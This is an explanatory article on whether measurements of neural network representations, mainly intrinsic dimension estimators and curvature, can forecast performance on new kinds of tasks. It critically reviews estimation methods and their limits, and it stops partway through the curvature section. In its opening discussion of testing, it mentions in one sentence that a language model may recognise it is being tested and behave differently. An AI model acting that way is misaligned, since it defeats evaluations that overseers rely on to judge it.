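# Can the geometry of neural network representations predict behaviour on novel tasks?

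## Representations, their geometry and the meaning of a novel task

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers from the list before it. The list a layer produces for an input is that input's representation at that layer. The numbers can serve as coordinates, so each representation is a point in space, and the representations of many inputs form a cloud. Researchers measure the cloud's shape by how many dimensions it has, how strongly it bends and how far apart the regions for different categories lie. Some hope that these measurements, taken on data like the network's training data, can predict how the network will perform on tasks outside that data.

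Researchers usually learn how a network performs by testing it, but tests have limitations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, describes several. Test questions leak into training data and inflate the score. Models reach the top score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) well before they have the broader ability it is meant to measure. A network may rely on a shortcut that works on the test and fails elsewhere, and a language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Tests also reveal only the failures that somebody thought to test for. Measuring the representations might reveal other failures before anyone deploys the model.

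Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, compare the idea to cholesterol, which doctors linked to heart disease well before anyone had mapped the biology behind the link. Their term for such a measurement is a marker: a single number computed from a model and familiar data, and used to forecast later performance. The hoped-for product resembles the tolerances that come with an engineering instrument, a comparison that Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) draw in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*

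### How a layer turns inputs into points

A layer consists of units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is the unit's activation. For a photograph of a cat, a layer of three units might produce the activations 0.2, 0 and 1.7, which are the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. The activations of a layer of *n* units give a point in *n*-dimensional space, and *n* is called the ambient dimension.

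Real layers are much wider. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues studied image classifiers such as VGG-16 in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (2019). A photograph enters that network as 150,528 numbers, three colour values for each of 224 × 224 pixels. It becomes 802,816 activations at the first layer they examined and 4,096 at the last layer before the output. Distances and angles in a space of 4,096 dimensions follow the same formulas as in three.

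The shape of the cloud affects how well the network's final layer, or readout, can separate the classes. In a typical classifier, the readout computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the activations before it, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The boundary between any two classes is therefore flat, which means a plane in three dimensions or its equivalent in more. If no flat boundary can separate the points for cats from the points for dogs, the readout will make mistakes whatever its weights.

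### Dimension and curvature in a rolled sheet of paper

Two numbers locate any spot on a sheet of paper, its distances from the left and bottom edges. If the sheet is rolled up loosely, like a swiss roll, each spot has three coordinates in the room, so the ambient dimension is three. Two numbers still locate the spot on the paper, so the intrinsic dimension is two.

A sheet of paper is an example of a manifold, a shape that looks flat when seen closely enough. In *Manifold learning*, Meila and Zhang (2023) define a smooth manifold of dimension *d* as a shape that resembles a piece of ordinary *d*-dimensional space around every point. Where two such pieces overlap, one can pass smoothly between their coordinates. The dimension *d* is the same whichever coordinates one picks. The surface of a globe has two dimensions, like the paper, even though at least two flat maps are needed to cover it.

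Their example from chemistry is closer to the case of a network. A molecule of ethanol has nine atoms with three coordinates each, so 27 numbers describe its configuration. Most of the variation comes from two groups of atoms rotating relative to the rest, which can be described by two angles. The possible configurations therefore lie near a two-dimensional, doughnut-shaped surface in the 27-dimensional space. A straight line from one configuration to another would pass through arrangements the molecule cannot take, so the relevant distance for a chemist is measured along the surface. The same holds for the roll, where two spots on neighbouring turns may be a millimetre apart through the air and twenty centimetres apart along the paper.

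Rolling the paper changes its curvature, or departure from flatness, in one sense but not in another. From outside, the rolled sheet is bent. But an ant that could measure only distances along the paper would find no change, because rolling doesn't stretch it. Gaussian curvature, the product of the strongest and weakest bending at a point, describes the curvature the ant could detect. A cylinder of radius *r* bends by 1/*r* around its circumference and by zero along its length, so its Gaussian curvature is zero, the same as a flat sheet's. A sphere of radius *r* bends by 1/*r* in every direction, so its Gaussian curvature is 1/*r*². Because this isn't zero, nobody can press orange peel flat without tearing it.

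How a sheet bends in the surrounding space can determine whether a linear readout works. Suppose the inner turns of a rolled sheet of paper are red and the outer turns are blue. A straight line separates the colours when the sheet is flat, but no plane separates them when it is rolled, because the blue paper surrounds the red. The sheet has intrinsic dimension two and zero Gaussian curvature in both cases, so neither measure can be used to tell whether a linear classifier will succeed.

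Researchers observe a network's representations only as scattered points, and assume that these lie near a manifold. Meila and Zhang call this the manifold assumption, and note that the existing statistical tests of it require facts about the manifold that researchers usually do not know. Dimension and curvature are therefore always estimates. Researchers also use the term "object manifold" for the set of representations of all inputs in one class, such as all photographs of cats. In practice, Chou and colleagues and others work with a cloud of sampled points for each class.

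### Training data, test data and distribution shift

Engineers train a network on examples with known answers, adjusting the weights to reduce its errors, and keep other examples back as test data. In the simplest case they split one collection at random, so the test examples are new to the network but come from the same source. The generalisation gap is the difference between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on these test examples.

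Statisticians describe the source as a probability distribution over pairs of an input *x* and its correct label *y*. Data from the training source are called in-distribution, and data from a different source are called out-of-distribution. A distribution shift is any difference between the two sources. Suppose a bank trains a network to predict which borrowers will default. If younger people start to apply, the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), has changed. If defaults become more common, the distribution of labels, *p*(*y*), has changed. If people with the same income and savings default more often than they used to, the relation between inputs and labels, *p*(*y*|*x*), has changed. A recession would probably change all three at once, and *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) describes almost all real shifts as mixtures in unknown proportions.

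When only the relation between input and label changes, the network, its inputs and all its representations stay the same. Any geometric quantity computed from them alone therefore also stays the same, even though the correct answers have changed.

### Probes and correlations

A classifier with ten output classes cannot name an eleventh, but researchers can test whether its representations would support the new task by training a linear probe. They freeze the network, take the representation *h* of each input at some layer, and fit a new readout softmax(*Wh* + *b*), where *W* and *b* are new weights and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Alain and Bengio (2016), who proposed the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, stress that the probe does not affect the network's own training. Fitting the probe is a convex problem, so the procedure cannot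 get stuck in a poor solution when a better one exists. The probe's accuracy shows how well flat boundaries separate the classes at that layer. It does not show that the network uses that separation, a caution that Barez and colleagues apply to probes in general.

Much of the evidence on geometry and performance consists of correlations. Researchers measure a geometric quantity and an accuracy for each of many networks, then plot each network as a point. Pearson's correlation coefficient, *r*, is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no linear trend. Because *r* does not depend on units, halving every accuracy leaves it unchanged. A third quantity, such as model size, may drive both the geometry and the accuracy. Researchers check for this with a partial correlation, which measures the correlation that remains after accounting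 for the third quantity. Even if a correlation remains, the geometric quantity may predict accuracy without explaining it.

### Five meanings of "novel"

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 400 papers that test how language-processing models cope with new data, and found no real agreement on which kind of generalisation matters. Papers on geometry have the same problem, since they use "novel task" to mean at least five different things.

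**New samples from the same source.** The network performs the same classification task as in training, but on new photographs from the collection that supplied its training data. The main comparison by Ansuini and colleagues uses this kind of novelty. It relates intrinsic dimension to test accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

In one kind of novel task, the inputs change but the classes stay the same, so the network needs no new readout. For example, someone may add noise to photographs, change their brightness or reduce them to coarse pixels. Engineers may also train a translation system on edited text and then run it on internet posts.

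**New classes with a newly trained readout.** Chou and colleagues train networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and evaluate them on CIFAR-100, which has different classes. For the evaluation, they train a linear probe on labelled examples of the new classes, so the task is new to the network but not to the probe. A forecast of the probe's accuracy therefore indicates how useful the representations would be to someone with labelled examples, but not how the original network would respond to an object from a new class. A standard ten-way classifier would assign that object to one of the ten old classes.

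**New combinations of known elements.** *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) describes an image by *k* concepts, each with *n* possible values, which gives *n*^*k* combinations. Ten concepts with ten values each give ten billion, so any training set covers only a small fraction of them. The paper requires a readout trained on a permitted subset to identify every concept correctly in all the combinations. For example, if a training set has many pictures of a cat on a person and none of a person on a cat, the query "a photo of a person" must still work on both. The framework leaves out how objects relate in space, so a model can meet this requirement without identifying which of the two is on top.

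A user can give a language model a wholly new task without changing its weights, by describing the task in words, perhaps with a few worked examples. This comes closest to what most people would call a novel task, but its novelty is also the hardest to verify. Hupkes and colleagues point out that the training data of large models are often not public, so it is hard for outsiders to check that a supposedly new item was not in them.

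Success on tasks that are novel in one of these senses may not carry over to tasks that are novel in another. Suppose that training draws all photographs of cats towards a single point and all photographs of dogs towards a second, distant one. This is ideal for telling new cats from new dogs, but a probe could not tell Siamese from Persian cats, because training has removed the differences between them.

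### Ranking, accuracy and behaviour

The word "predict" is just as ambiguous. Machine-learning researchers call any output of a model a prediction. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from the scientific sense, in which a hypothesis yields an expectation that an observation can contradict. Forecasts about networks are predictions in the scientific sense, but they differ greatly in what they specify.

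The easiest forecast to make is how models will rank in accuracy. It requires only a marker that rises and falls with accuracy. In one study, Chou and colleagues take 20 network designs, each published with two alternative sets of weights, and use geometry to choose the set that will do better on other image collections. They can choose correctly without knowing whether the better set will score 90 per cent or 40.

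To forecast accuracy itself, a researcher also needs a formula that converts the marker into a percentage. The formula may come from theory or from a line fitted to other models. Using a fitted line requires assuming that it also holds for the new model and task, which is a stronger assumption than that the models' ranking stays the same.

An accuracy figure is still of little use for predicting single cases. Two classifiers that each score 80 per cent on the same hundred images may miss the same twenty, or may miss forty different ones between them. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, averaged 79.8 per cent on a well-known mathematics competition, but that this average gives no informed estimate for a particular question, even one known to be easy. They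 aim to forecast success or failure on each item. Such forecasts are much more specific, but a doctor who knows that a model will get a medical question wrong still does not know which wrong drug it will recommend.

The hardest thing to predict is a network's particular outputs. Li and colleagues built a small case in which such a prediction is possible. They trained networks to accept or reject strings of parentheses, using only strings on which two rules agree: accept if the numbers of opening and closing parentheses match, or accept if the parentheses nest properly. A network can score perfectly on these strings by following either rule. The rules disagree on the string "())(", where the counts match but the nesting fails. Anyone who can determine from a network's internals which rule it follows can therefore predict its answers on new strings. Li and colleagues looked for the rule in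 attention patterns, which record how much weight a network gives to each part of its input, rather than in dimension or curvature.

Predicting the exact output of systems that write long and varied texts may be unrealistic. For such systems, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues for predicting indicators such as performance and safety instead of full traces of behaviour. This narrower goal is reasonable as long as everyone keeps track of which indicator is meant. Much of the literature on geometry predicts rankings but is cited as though it predicted behaviour. The papers' own wording encourages this. For example, Chou and colleagues look for signals that "reliably predict how a model will behave under distribution shift", but their main experiments measure the accuracy of a linear probe.

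Lee and colleagues use an imagined case to show what a geometric forecast of behaviour would involve. A system that translates English into Spanish has to give "the doctor" a grammatical gender. Suppose no one has ever thought of gender bias in translation. A researcher studying the representations of the training sentences notices that the features for profession and gender are entangled, writes test sentences about female doctors, and expects the system to get them wrong. The researcher has then predicted a kind of error, on a kind of input, that no existing test covered. Lee and colleagues add that such a forecast requires committing to a specific quantity, such as the angles between subspaces, the intrinsic dimension or the distances between groups of concepts. Each of these leads to a different expectation about where the model will fail.

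## Estimating intrinsic dimension, and what the estimates measure

To use intrinsic dimension in a forecast, a researcher must first estimate it from a finite set of points. Most methods rely on how volume grows with distance. Doubling the radius around a point takes in twice the length on a curve, four times the area on a flat sheet, and about 2^*d* times the volume on a *d*-dimensional manifold. These methods can therefore estimate *d* from the distances between a point and its neighbours.

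### The two-nearest-neighbour estimator

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, the estimator that Ansuini and colleagues used. TwoNN needs only two distances for each point: *r*₁ to its nearest neighbour and *r*₂ to its second-nearest. Facco and colleagues assume that the density of points is roughly constant in each small neighbourhood.

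Draw a ball around a point that just reaches its second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is somewhere inside, and at constant density it is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. The chance that it lies within a smaller radius *r*₂/*m* is the smaller ball's share of the volume, (1/*m*)^*d*. It lies there exactly when the ratio μ = *r*₂/*r*₁ is greater than *m*, so

P(μ > *m*) = *m*^(−*d*).

The ratio of the distance to a point's second neighbour to the distance to its first follows a Pareto distribution, whose tail falls off as a power of the ratio. In two dimensions, a quarter of the points should have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first, compared with only about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. In high dimensions, most ratios are therefore just above one. The distribution doesn't depend on the density of points, so the density may vary across the cloud, provided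 that it hardly changes between a point and its second neighbour.

The corresponding probability density is *d* μ^(−*d*−1). For *N* points with independent ratios, the log-likelihood of a dimension *d* is *N* log *d* − (*d* + 1) Σ log μᵢ. Setting its derivative to zero gives the estimate

*d* = *N* / Σ log μᵢ.

For five points with ratios 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 1.05 and 1.3, the natural logarithms are 0.095, 0.182, 0.405, 0.049 and 0.262. These sum to about 0.99, so the estimate is 5/0.99, or about 5.

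Five points are far too few in practice. *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2022) gives an unbiased version of the estimator, which replaces *N* with *N* − 1, and a formula for its confidence interval. In the example, the corrected estimate is 4.0, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.3. Thousands of points make the interval narrow, but it covers only sampling error and assumes that the model of the neighbourhood is right.

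Facco and colleagues fit a straight line to the distribution of the ratios instead of using the formula, and discard the largest tenth of the ratios. On 2,500 points from a Swiss roll they obtained 2.01, close to the true value of two. Discarding the largest ratios made no difference there, but it raised the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16 for a 20-dimensional cloud with many outlying points.

### Estimators with larger neighbourhoods

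Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel had proposed a maximum-likelihood estimator in 2004 that uses *k* neighbours. If *T*ⱼ is the distance from a point to its *j*-th neighbour, the estimate at that point is

*d* = [ (1/(*k* − 1)) Σ log(*T*ₖ/*T*ⱼ) ]^(−1), with the sum running from *j* = 1 to *k* − 1.

For *k* = 2 this is 1/log μ, the TwoNN formula for a single point. It gives one local intrinsic dimension per point, and these must be combined into a single figure. David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani pointed out that the theory calls for averaging the reciprocals of the local estimates, then inverting the result. In the example above, the five local estimates are 10.5, 5.5, 2.5, 20.5 and 3.8. Their method gives 5, as before, while averaging the estimates directly gives 8.6. The discrepancy due to sampling noise shrinks as *k* grows. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment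 and Generalization in AI Models* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) averages the local estimates directly, but uses 100 neighbours in its main analysis. Two papers that both report a "maximum-likelihood" dimension may therefore have averaged their local estimates differently.

Denti and colleagues' own estimator, Gride, compares two neighbours that may both be far away. For neighbours number *n*₁ and *n*₂, the ratio of the distances has density

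*d* (μ^*d* − 1)^(*n*₂−*n*₁−1) / [ μ^((*n*₂−1)*d*+1) B(*n*₂ − *n*₁, *n*₁) ],

where B is the beta function, a normalising constant. With *n*₁ = 1 and *n*₂ = 2 this reduces to the TwoNN density. In general no formula gives the best *d* directly, but the likelihood has a single peak, which a computer finds easily. Denti and colleagues usually set *n*₂ to twice *n*₁.

They tested it on 5,000 points along a spiral in three-dimensional space, with random noise added to each coordinate. One number specifies a position on the spiral, so without the noise the intrinsic dimension is one.

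| Estimator | Neighbours compared | Estimate | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoNN, all points | 1st and 2nd | 2.99 | 2.91 to 3.08 |
| TwoNN, 0.1 per cent of points | 1st and 2nd | 1.71 | 0.69 to 4.37 |
| Gride | 2nd and 4th | 3.01 | 2.95 to 3.07 |
| Gride | 100th and 200th | 2.70 | 2.69 to 2.71 |
| Gride | 750th and 1,500th | 1.00 | 1.00 to 1.00 |

TwoNN's estimate of three is correct at short distances, because the noise spreads the points in all three directions. Its narrow confidence interval still excludes one, the estimate a researcher would want. Taking a small random subset of the points reduces the influence of the noise by moving neighbours farther apart, but it leaves very little data. Gride uses all the points at the larger distance, but it requires the density to be nearly constant and the manifold nearly flat across a much larger neighbourhood.

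### Why linear measures give different answers

Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which a cloud varies most. The variances along these directions are the eigenvalues λᵢ of the covariance matrix. Some researchers count how many directions they need to cover, say, 90 per cent of the variance. Others compute the participation ratio,

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

which some papers call the effective dimension. If the variance is spread equally over *m* directions, the participation ratio is *m*. If one direction dominates, it is close to one.

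These measures count the directions in which the cloud of points extends, weighted by the variance along each, and the result can be larger or smaller than the intrinsic dimension. A circle has intrinsic dimension one and a participation ratio of two. A flat strip ten times as long as it is wide has intrinsic dimension two, but the variances along its length and width are in the ratio 100 to 1, so its participation ratio is only 1.02.

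The gap can be very large. For example, if each image shows a single bright dot somewhere along a row of 200 pixels, one number, the dot's position, is enough to describe it. But dots in different places light up different pixels, so the variance across images is spread over more than a hundred perpendicular directions.

Ansuini and colleagues found such a gap in the image classifier VGG-16. In its last hidden layer, about 200 principal components were needed to cover 90 per cent of the variance, whereas the TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension was about 18. The figure of 200 depends on the choice of 90 per cent, since the eigenvalues fell off smoothly with no natural cut-off.

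TwoNN might have underestimated the dimension of a flat, 200-dimensional cloud. As a check, it was also run on artificial points drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the real representations. Its estimate for the artificial points was far higher and kept growing as more points were added, while its estimate for the real points stayed low and stable. Underestimation alone therefore cannot explain the estimate of 18.

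They concluded that the representations lie on a curved manifold. However, many small flat patches pointing in different directions would produce the same gap, because the principal components would count the directions of all the patches, while a point's nearest neighbours would mostly lie in its own patch. The comparison shows that the representations do not form a single flat Gaussian cloud, but it does not show that they lie on a curved manifold.

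### Dependence on scale

Like the noisy spiral, real data have no single dimension that holds at all distances. Facco and colleagues took 50,000 points from a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. With samples of about 1,000 points, TwoNN estimated the dimension as two. In larger samples, neighbours were close enough together for the noise to raise the estimate. With only a handful of points, the estimate fell towards one, since two points always lie on a line. They recommend taking the dimension from a plateau, a range of sample sizes over which the estimate barely changes. They describe the result as the number of "soft" directions, those in which the data vary appreciably.

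With Gride, researchers look for the plateau by varying the neighbourhood instead of the sample, which leaves room for judgement. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024), for example, chose the neighbourhood size by visual inspection. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues, 2026) selects a neighbourhood size for each point separately.

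Changing the scale can even reverse which of two sets of representations has the higher estimated dimension. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compares 10,000 passages ending in a noun with 10,000 ending in a preposition. It applies Gride, with the 64th and 128th neighbours, to the representations of the last word in Qwen3-8B, a language model. At this scale, nouns had a much higher estimated dimension than prepositions at nearly every layer, which might suggest that nouns have richer meanings.

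But the noun passages contained more than 2,600 different nouns, and the preposition passages only about 43 prepositions. Each preposition appeared about 230 times on average, so the 128 nearest neighbours of a passage could all end in the same word. Each noun appeared about four times, so nearly all the neighbours had to end in other words. The preposition estimate mostly measured how one word's representation varies with context, while the noun estimate measured how the representations of different words are arranged. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each kind, with 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

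They also derived where the switch should occur. If *N* passages are divided evenly among *n* final words, each word has *N*/*n* passages, so a passage's *k*-th nearest neighbour must end in a different word once *k* reaches *N*/*n*. This prediction has no fitted parameters, and the estimates changed at this point in all the models they tested. The same argument may apply to image classes, in which case an estimate that uses more neighbours than there are photographs per class would partly measure how the classes are arranged.

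### Underestimation in high dimensions

Neighbourhood methods assume that a point's nearest neighbours are close to it, which in high dimensions requires impossibly many points. A researcher needs about 100 points in a two-dimensional ball, and about 10²⁰ in a twenty-dimensional one, for a point at the centre to have a neighbour within a tenth of the radius. With 500 points in 100 dimensions, the nearest neighbour is typically at 94 per cent of the radius. The neighbourhood then includes the edge of the cloud, where the assumption of constant density fails, and the estimate is too low. Erba, Gherardi and Rotondo (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension estimation for locally undersampled data*, judge all the estimators then available unreliable under such conditions.

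Ansuini and colleagues found TwoNN accurate up to a dimension of about 20 and treated larger values as lower bounds. They got similar accuracy when they placed artificial data of known dimension in a space of 100,000 dimensions, so the width of the layer does not explain the limit. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) drew 5,000 points from balls of known dimension. They found that TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator (with various numbers of neighbours) both underestimate the dimension, and that the shortfall grows drastically as the true dimension increases.

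One remedy is to calibrate the estimate against simulated data, as DANCo does. It simulates points from a ball of each candidate dimension, using the same sample size as the real data, and picks the dimension whose neighbour distances and angles best match those of the real data. The simulated points have the same shortage of neighbours, so much of the error should cancel. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) compared ten estimators on 24 artificial manifolds. DANCo had an average error of 6 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for TwoNN and 19 per cent for the maximum-likelihood estimator.

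Calibration works less well on real networks. Huang and colleagues applied two calibrated versions of Gride to the same activations from four image classifiers. The first version matched the average angle between neighbours and the spread of the angles, and the second matched only the spread. At the layers where the second version's estimates peaked, they ranged from 115 to 248, while the first version's ranged from 17 to 37. Nobody knows the true dimension at those layers, so the simulations can't be used to tell which version is closer. The overall profile was more robust. Estimates from the second version, TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator all rose through the early layers and fell towards the output.

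### Why intrinsic dimension cannot rise from layer to layer

Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true dimension cannot rise as the estimates do in that profile. Ansuini and colleagues had earlier found the same profile in 14 image classifiers, and the estimates for most of them peaked at 100 to 120 about a third of the way through the network. Many later papers interpret the rise as the network expanding its representations.

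TwoNN, Gride and the maximum-likelihood estimator all approach the pointwise dimension as the amount of data grows without limit. The pointwise dimension is the limit of log *p*(*r*)/log *r* as *r* shrinks to zero, where *p*(*r*) is the probability that an input lies within distance *r* of a given point. For instance, if *p*(*r*) is proportional to *r*², the dimension is two.

The proof only requires a layer to be a Lipschitz map, which means that it stretches the distance between any two inputs by at most a fixed factor *L*. All inputs within *r*/*L* of a point *x* then land within *r* of its output, so the probability of landing within *r* of that output is at least *p*(*r*/*L*). If *p*(*r*) = *c r*^*d*, this is *c L*^(−*d*) *r*^*d*. The constant factor *L*^(−*d*) does not matter in the limit, so the output's dimension is at most *d*. It can be lower, for example if the layer flattens a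 sheet into a line.

Linear and convolutional layers, pooling and the usual activation functions are all Lipschitz, and so is any chain of them. The argument also covers data that lie on several separate manifolds. In ResNet-34, another image classifier, the estimates rose even when Schulte and Rügamer measured each class of photographs separately. They conclude that the estimates are "not at all indicative" of the underlying dimension, even for comparing layers.

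Preprocessing alone can also raise the estimated dimension. Huang and colleagues normalized photographs of koalas by subtracting each photograph's average pixel value and dividing by its standard deviation. This is Lipschitz as long as no photograph is almost uniform, and it can only remove degrees of freedom. Yet DANCo's estimate of the intrinsic dimension rose from 25 to 72.

### Attention and single-token representations

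The theorem needs an extra condition for transformers, the design behind most language models. A transformer keeps one representation for each token (a word or part of a word) and updates it by self-attention, which mixes in the representations of other tokens. Standard self-attention has no overall limit *L*, because it multiplies its inputs with one another and so can stretch distances without bound as the inputs grow. Schulte and Rügamer acknowledge this in an appendix and restrict the theorem to bounded sets of inputs, on which a limit does exist. The restriction matters little, because pixel values are bounded and the pointwise dimension depends only on the immediate surroundings of each point.

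A more serious difficulty is that, for language models, they measure only the last token's representation at each layer. The next layer computes that token's new representation from the representations of all the tokens so far, so it is not a function of the old one alone. The theorem's limit applies to the full set of token representations, not to a single token's.

The contradiction between theory and measurement holds for convolutional networks, where researchers record a whole layer at a time, but not for Schulte and Rügamer's measurements of vision transformers, which record only the classification token. This token starts as the same vector for every image, so its representations before the first layer form a single point, which has dimension zero. After that they vary with the image, so their dimension can rise even though every layer satisfies the theorem's conditions.

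Schulte and Rügamer's second argument is about text. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its possible prompts, and therefore their representations, can be listed one by one. Every representation that occurs has some positive probability, so *p*(*r*) does not shrink to zero, and the dimension is exactly zero at every layer. This is correct, but the same reasoning would give digital photographs dimension zero, because they are also finite in number. Schulte and Rügamer reply that the light behind a photograph varies continuously and the pixels only approximate it, whereas nothing lies between one word and the next.

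The distinction is reasonable, but it requires idealising images and not text. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens, and no sample could be dense enough to reveal the gaps between all of them. The result does establish that the strict dimension is zero for a language model, so an estimate of 20 is not an estimate of that dimension.

### Neighbour ratios and the eigenvalue spectrum

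If the estimates do not track the true dimension, something else must make them rise and fall together in so many networks. Schulte and Rügamer first looked at neighbour distances in three language models. In the early layers, the distances to the nearest and to the 64th neighbour grew by similar amounts. Adding the same amount to two distances moves their ratio towards one, and ratios near one give high estimates. For example, adding 10 to distances of 1 and 1.5 lowers their ratio from 1.5 to about 1.05.

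They attribute the growing distances to an expansion of the whole cloud, since the representations also grow longer from layer to layer. But expansion alone is not enough, because doubling every distance leaves the ratios between them unchanged. The shape of the cloud must change as well. And in the convolutional networks, the representations tended to become shorter with depth.

Schulte and Rügamer therefore computed the entropy of the normalised eigenvalues, −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of the variance along the *i*-th principal direction. The entropy is high when many directions share the variance and low when a few dominate, and it is closely related to the participation ratio, 1/Σ *p*ᵢ². It rose and fell across layers much as the Gride and TwoNN estimates did, in language models, vision transformers and convolutional networks. They suggest that the intrinsic-dimension estimates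 reflect how the variance is spread over linear directions.

They base the match on the shapes of plotted curves and report no correlation coefficient. The spread of variance may influence the dimension estimates, but Ansuini and colleagues' controls show that it does not determine them. Their artificial Gaussian points had the same covariance as the real representations, and so the same entropy, but a far higher TwoNN estimate. In networks with random weights, the number of principal components followed much the same profile as in trained networks, while the TwoNN estimate stayed nearly flat.

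### A reply from scale

The theorem concerns the limit of zero distance, but estimators use points that are a finite distance apart. Suppose 1,000 points are scattered over a ribbon one metre long and a tenth of a millimetre wide. Neighbouring points are about a millimetre apart along the ribbon, ten times its width, so TwoNN gives about one. If a layer then stretches the ribbon's width a thousandfold, to ten centimetres, neighbouring points are about a centimetre apart, a tenth of the width, and TwoNN gives about two.

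The layer is a Lipschitz map with *L* = 1,000, and the ribbon has dimension two before and after. The estimator correctly counts the directions visible at the spacing of the points, so the rise in its estimate is not an error and does not contradict the theorem. The constant *L*^(−*d*) drops out of the proof because its effect vanishes in the limit, but it can determine the estimate at the distances where researchers measure.

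This reply lets us keep the estimates as descriptions of a cloud of points at a stated scale, which is close to what Facco and colleagues meant by soft directions. Schulte and Rügamer propose a test for future estimators, that their values should never increase from one layer to the next. The reply is also a reason to doubt this test, because an estimator that handled the ribbon correctly at the available spacing would fail it.

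The reply does not support the claim that early layers create new degrees of freedom, since the ribbon's second dimension was there all along. It also leaves the underestimation in high dimensions, which affects the peak values most. And it makes layers harder to compare, because each layer changes the distances between points, so an estimate from the same number of neighbours measures the cloud at a different scale.

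If real layers widen thin directions in this way, adding data should raise the estimates at early layers, just as a million points on the original ribbon would reveal its width. Ansuini and colleagues varied the sample size for one network from 90 to 1,440 images and found stable estimates. But on a 20-dimensional manifold, that sixteenfold increase would bring neighbours only about 13 per cent closer. Halving the distance would take about a million times as many points, so this explanation is very hard to test where the estimates are high.

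The ribbon also shows why estimated dimension can change without affecting performance. Stretching the ribbon doubles the estimate, but a flat boundary can still separate the same groups of points, because a linear readout can offset the stretch with larger or smaller weights. The best possible linear readout therefore makes the same predictions. In practice the stretch may still matter, because noise can obscure variation along a thin direction and training methods often penalise large weights.

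## Estimating curvature

A straight line and a spiral both have intrinsic dimension one, so researchers must also estimate curvature to tell them apart. "Curvature" can refer to several quantities, and a shape can have one kind of curvature but not another.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic curvature

A circle of radius *r* has curvature 1/*r*, and the curvature of any smooth curve at a point is that of the circle that fits it best there. A surface can bend by different amounts in different directions. To describe this, lay a flat plane against the surface at a point (the tangent plane) and measure the surface's height above it. Near the point, the height is approximately

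*z* = ½(κ₁*s*₁² + κ₂*s*₂²),

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are distances along two perpendicular directions in the plane. The numbers κ₁ and κ₂ are the principal curvatures. They are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the height. A *d*-dimensional manifold in *D*-dimensional space can bend into *D* − *d* perpendicular directions, and Liu and Tsai (2026), in *Extrinsic Curvature Estimation by Closest Point Projection of Rays*, define a separate Hessian for each.

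Principal curvatures are extrinsic, meaning they depend on how the shape sits in the space around it. Intrinsic curvature depends only on distances within the shape. For a surface, it is the Gaussian curvature, κ₁κ₂. A rolled sheet of paper has zero Gaussian curvature even though one of its principal curvatures is nonzero.

For manifolds of two or more dimensions, one measure of intrinsic curvature compares the volume of a small ball within the manifold with that of a flat ball of the same radius. As Chen, Latifi Jebelli and Rockmore (2025) explain in *Curvature of high-dimensional data*, the ball has less volume than the flat one where curvature is positive, as on a sphere, and more where it is negative, as on a saddle. The Gauss equation gives the intrinsic curvature from the same second derivatives as the extrinsic curvature. The extrinsic curvature can't be calculated from the intrinsic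 curvature, since a flat sheet and a rolled one have the same intrinsic curvature but different extrinsic curvature. A curve has no intrinsic curvature, because measurements made along it can't detect a bend.

### Fitting a curved patch to near-copies of an image

Kaufman and Azencot (2023), in *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds*, estimate extrinsic curvature in image classifiers with a method called curvature-aware manifold learning. The method needs many points close together, but the representations of ordinary photographs are too far apart. Yu, Long and Hopcroft (2018), in *Curvature-based Comparison of Two Neural Networks*, found an average distance of about 320 units between the representations of different photographs at one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. So they made slightly altered copies of each photograph, whose representations were within 0.9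 units of one another.

Kaufman and Azencot make such near-copies by treating each colour channel of an image as a matrix. Singular value decomposition splits the matrix into a sum of simple patterns, each weighted by a singular value. The patterns with the smallest values carry only faint detail. Kaufman and Azencot delete a different combination of the ten smallest values for each copy, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 images that look almost the same as the original.

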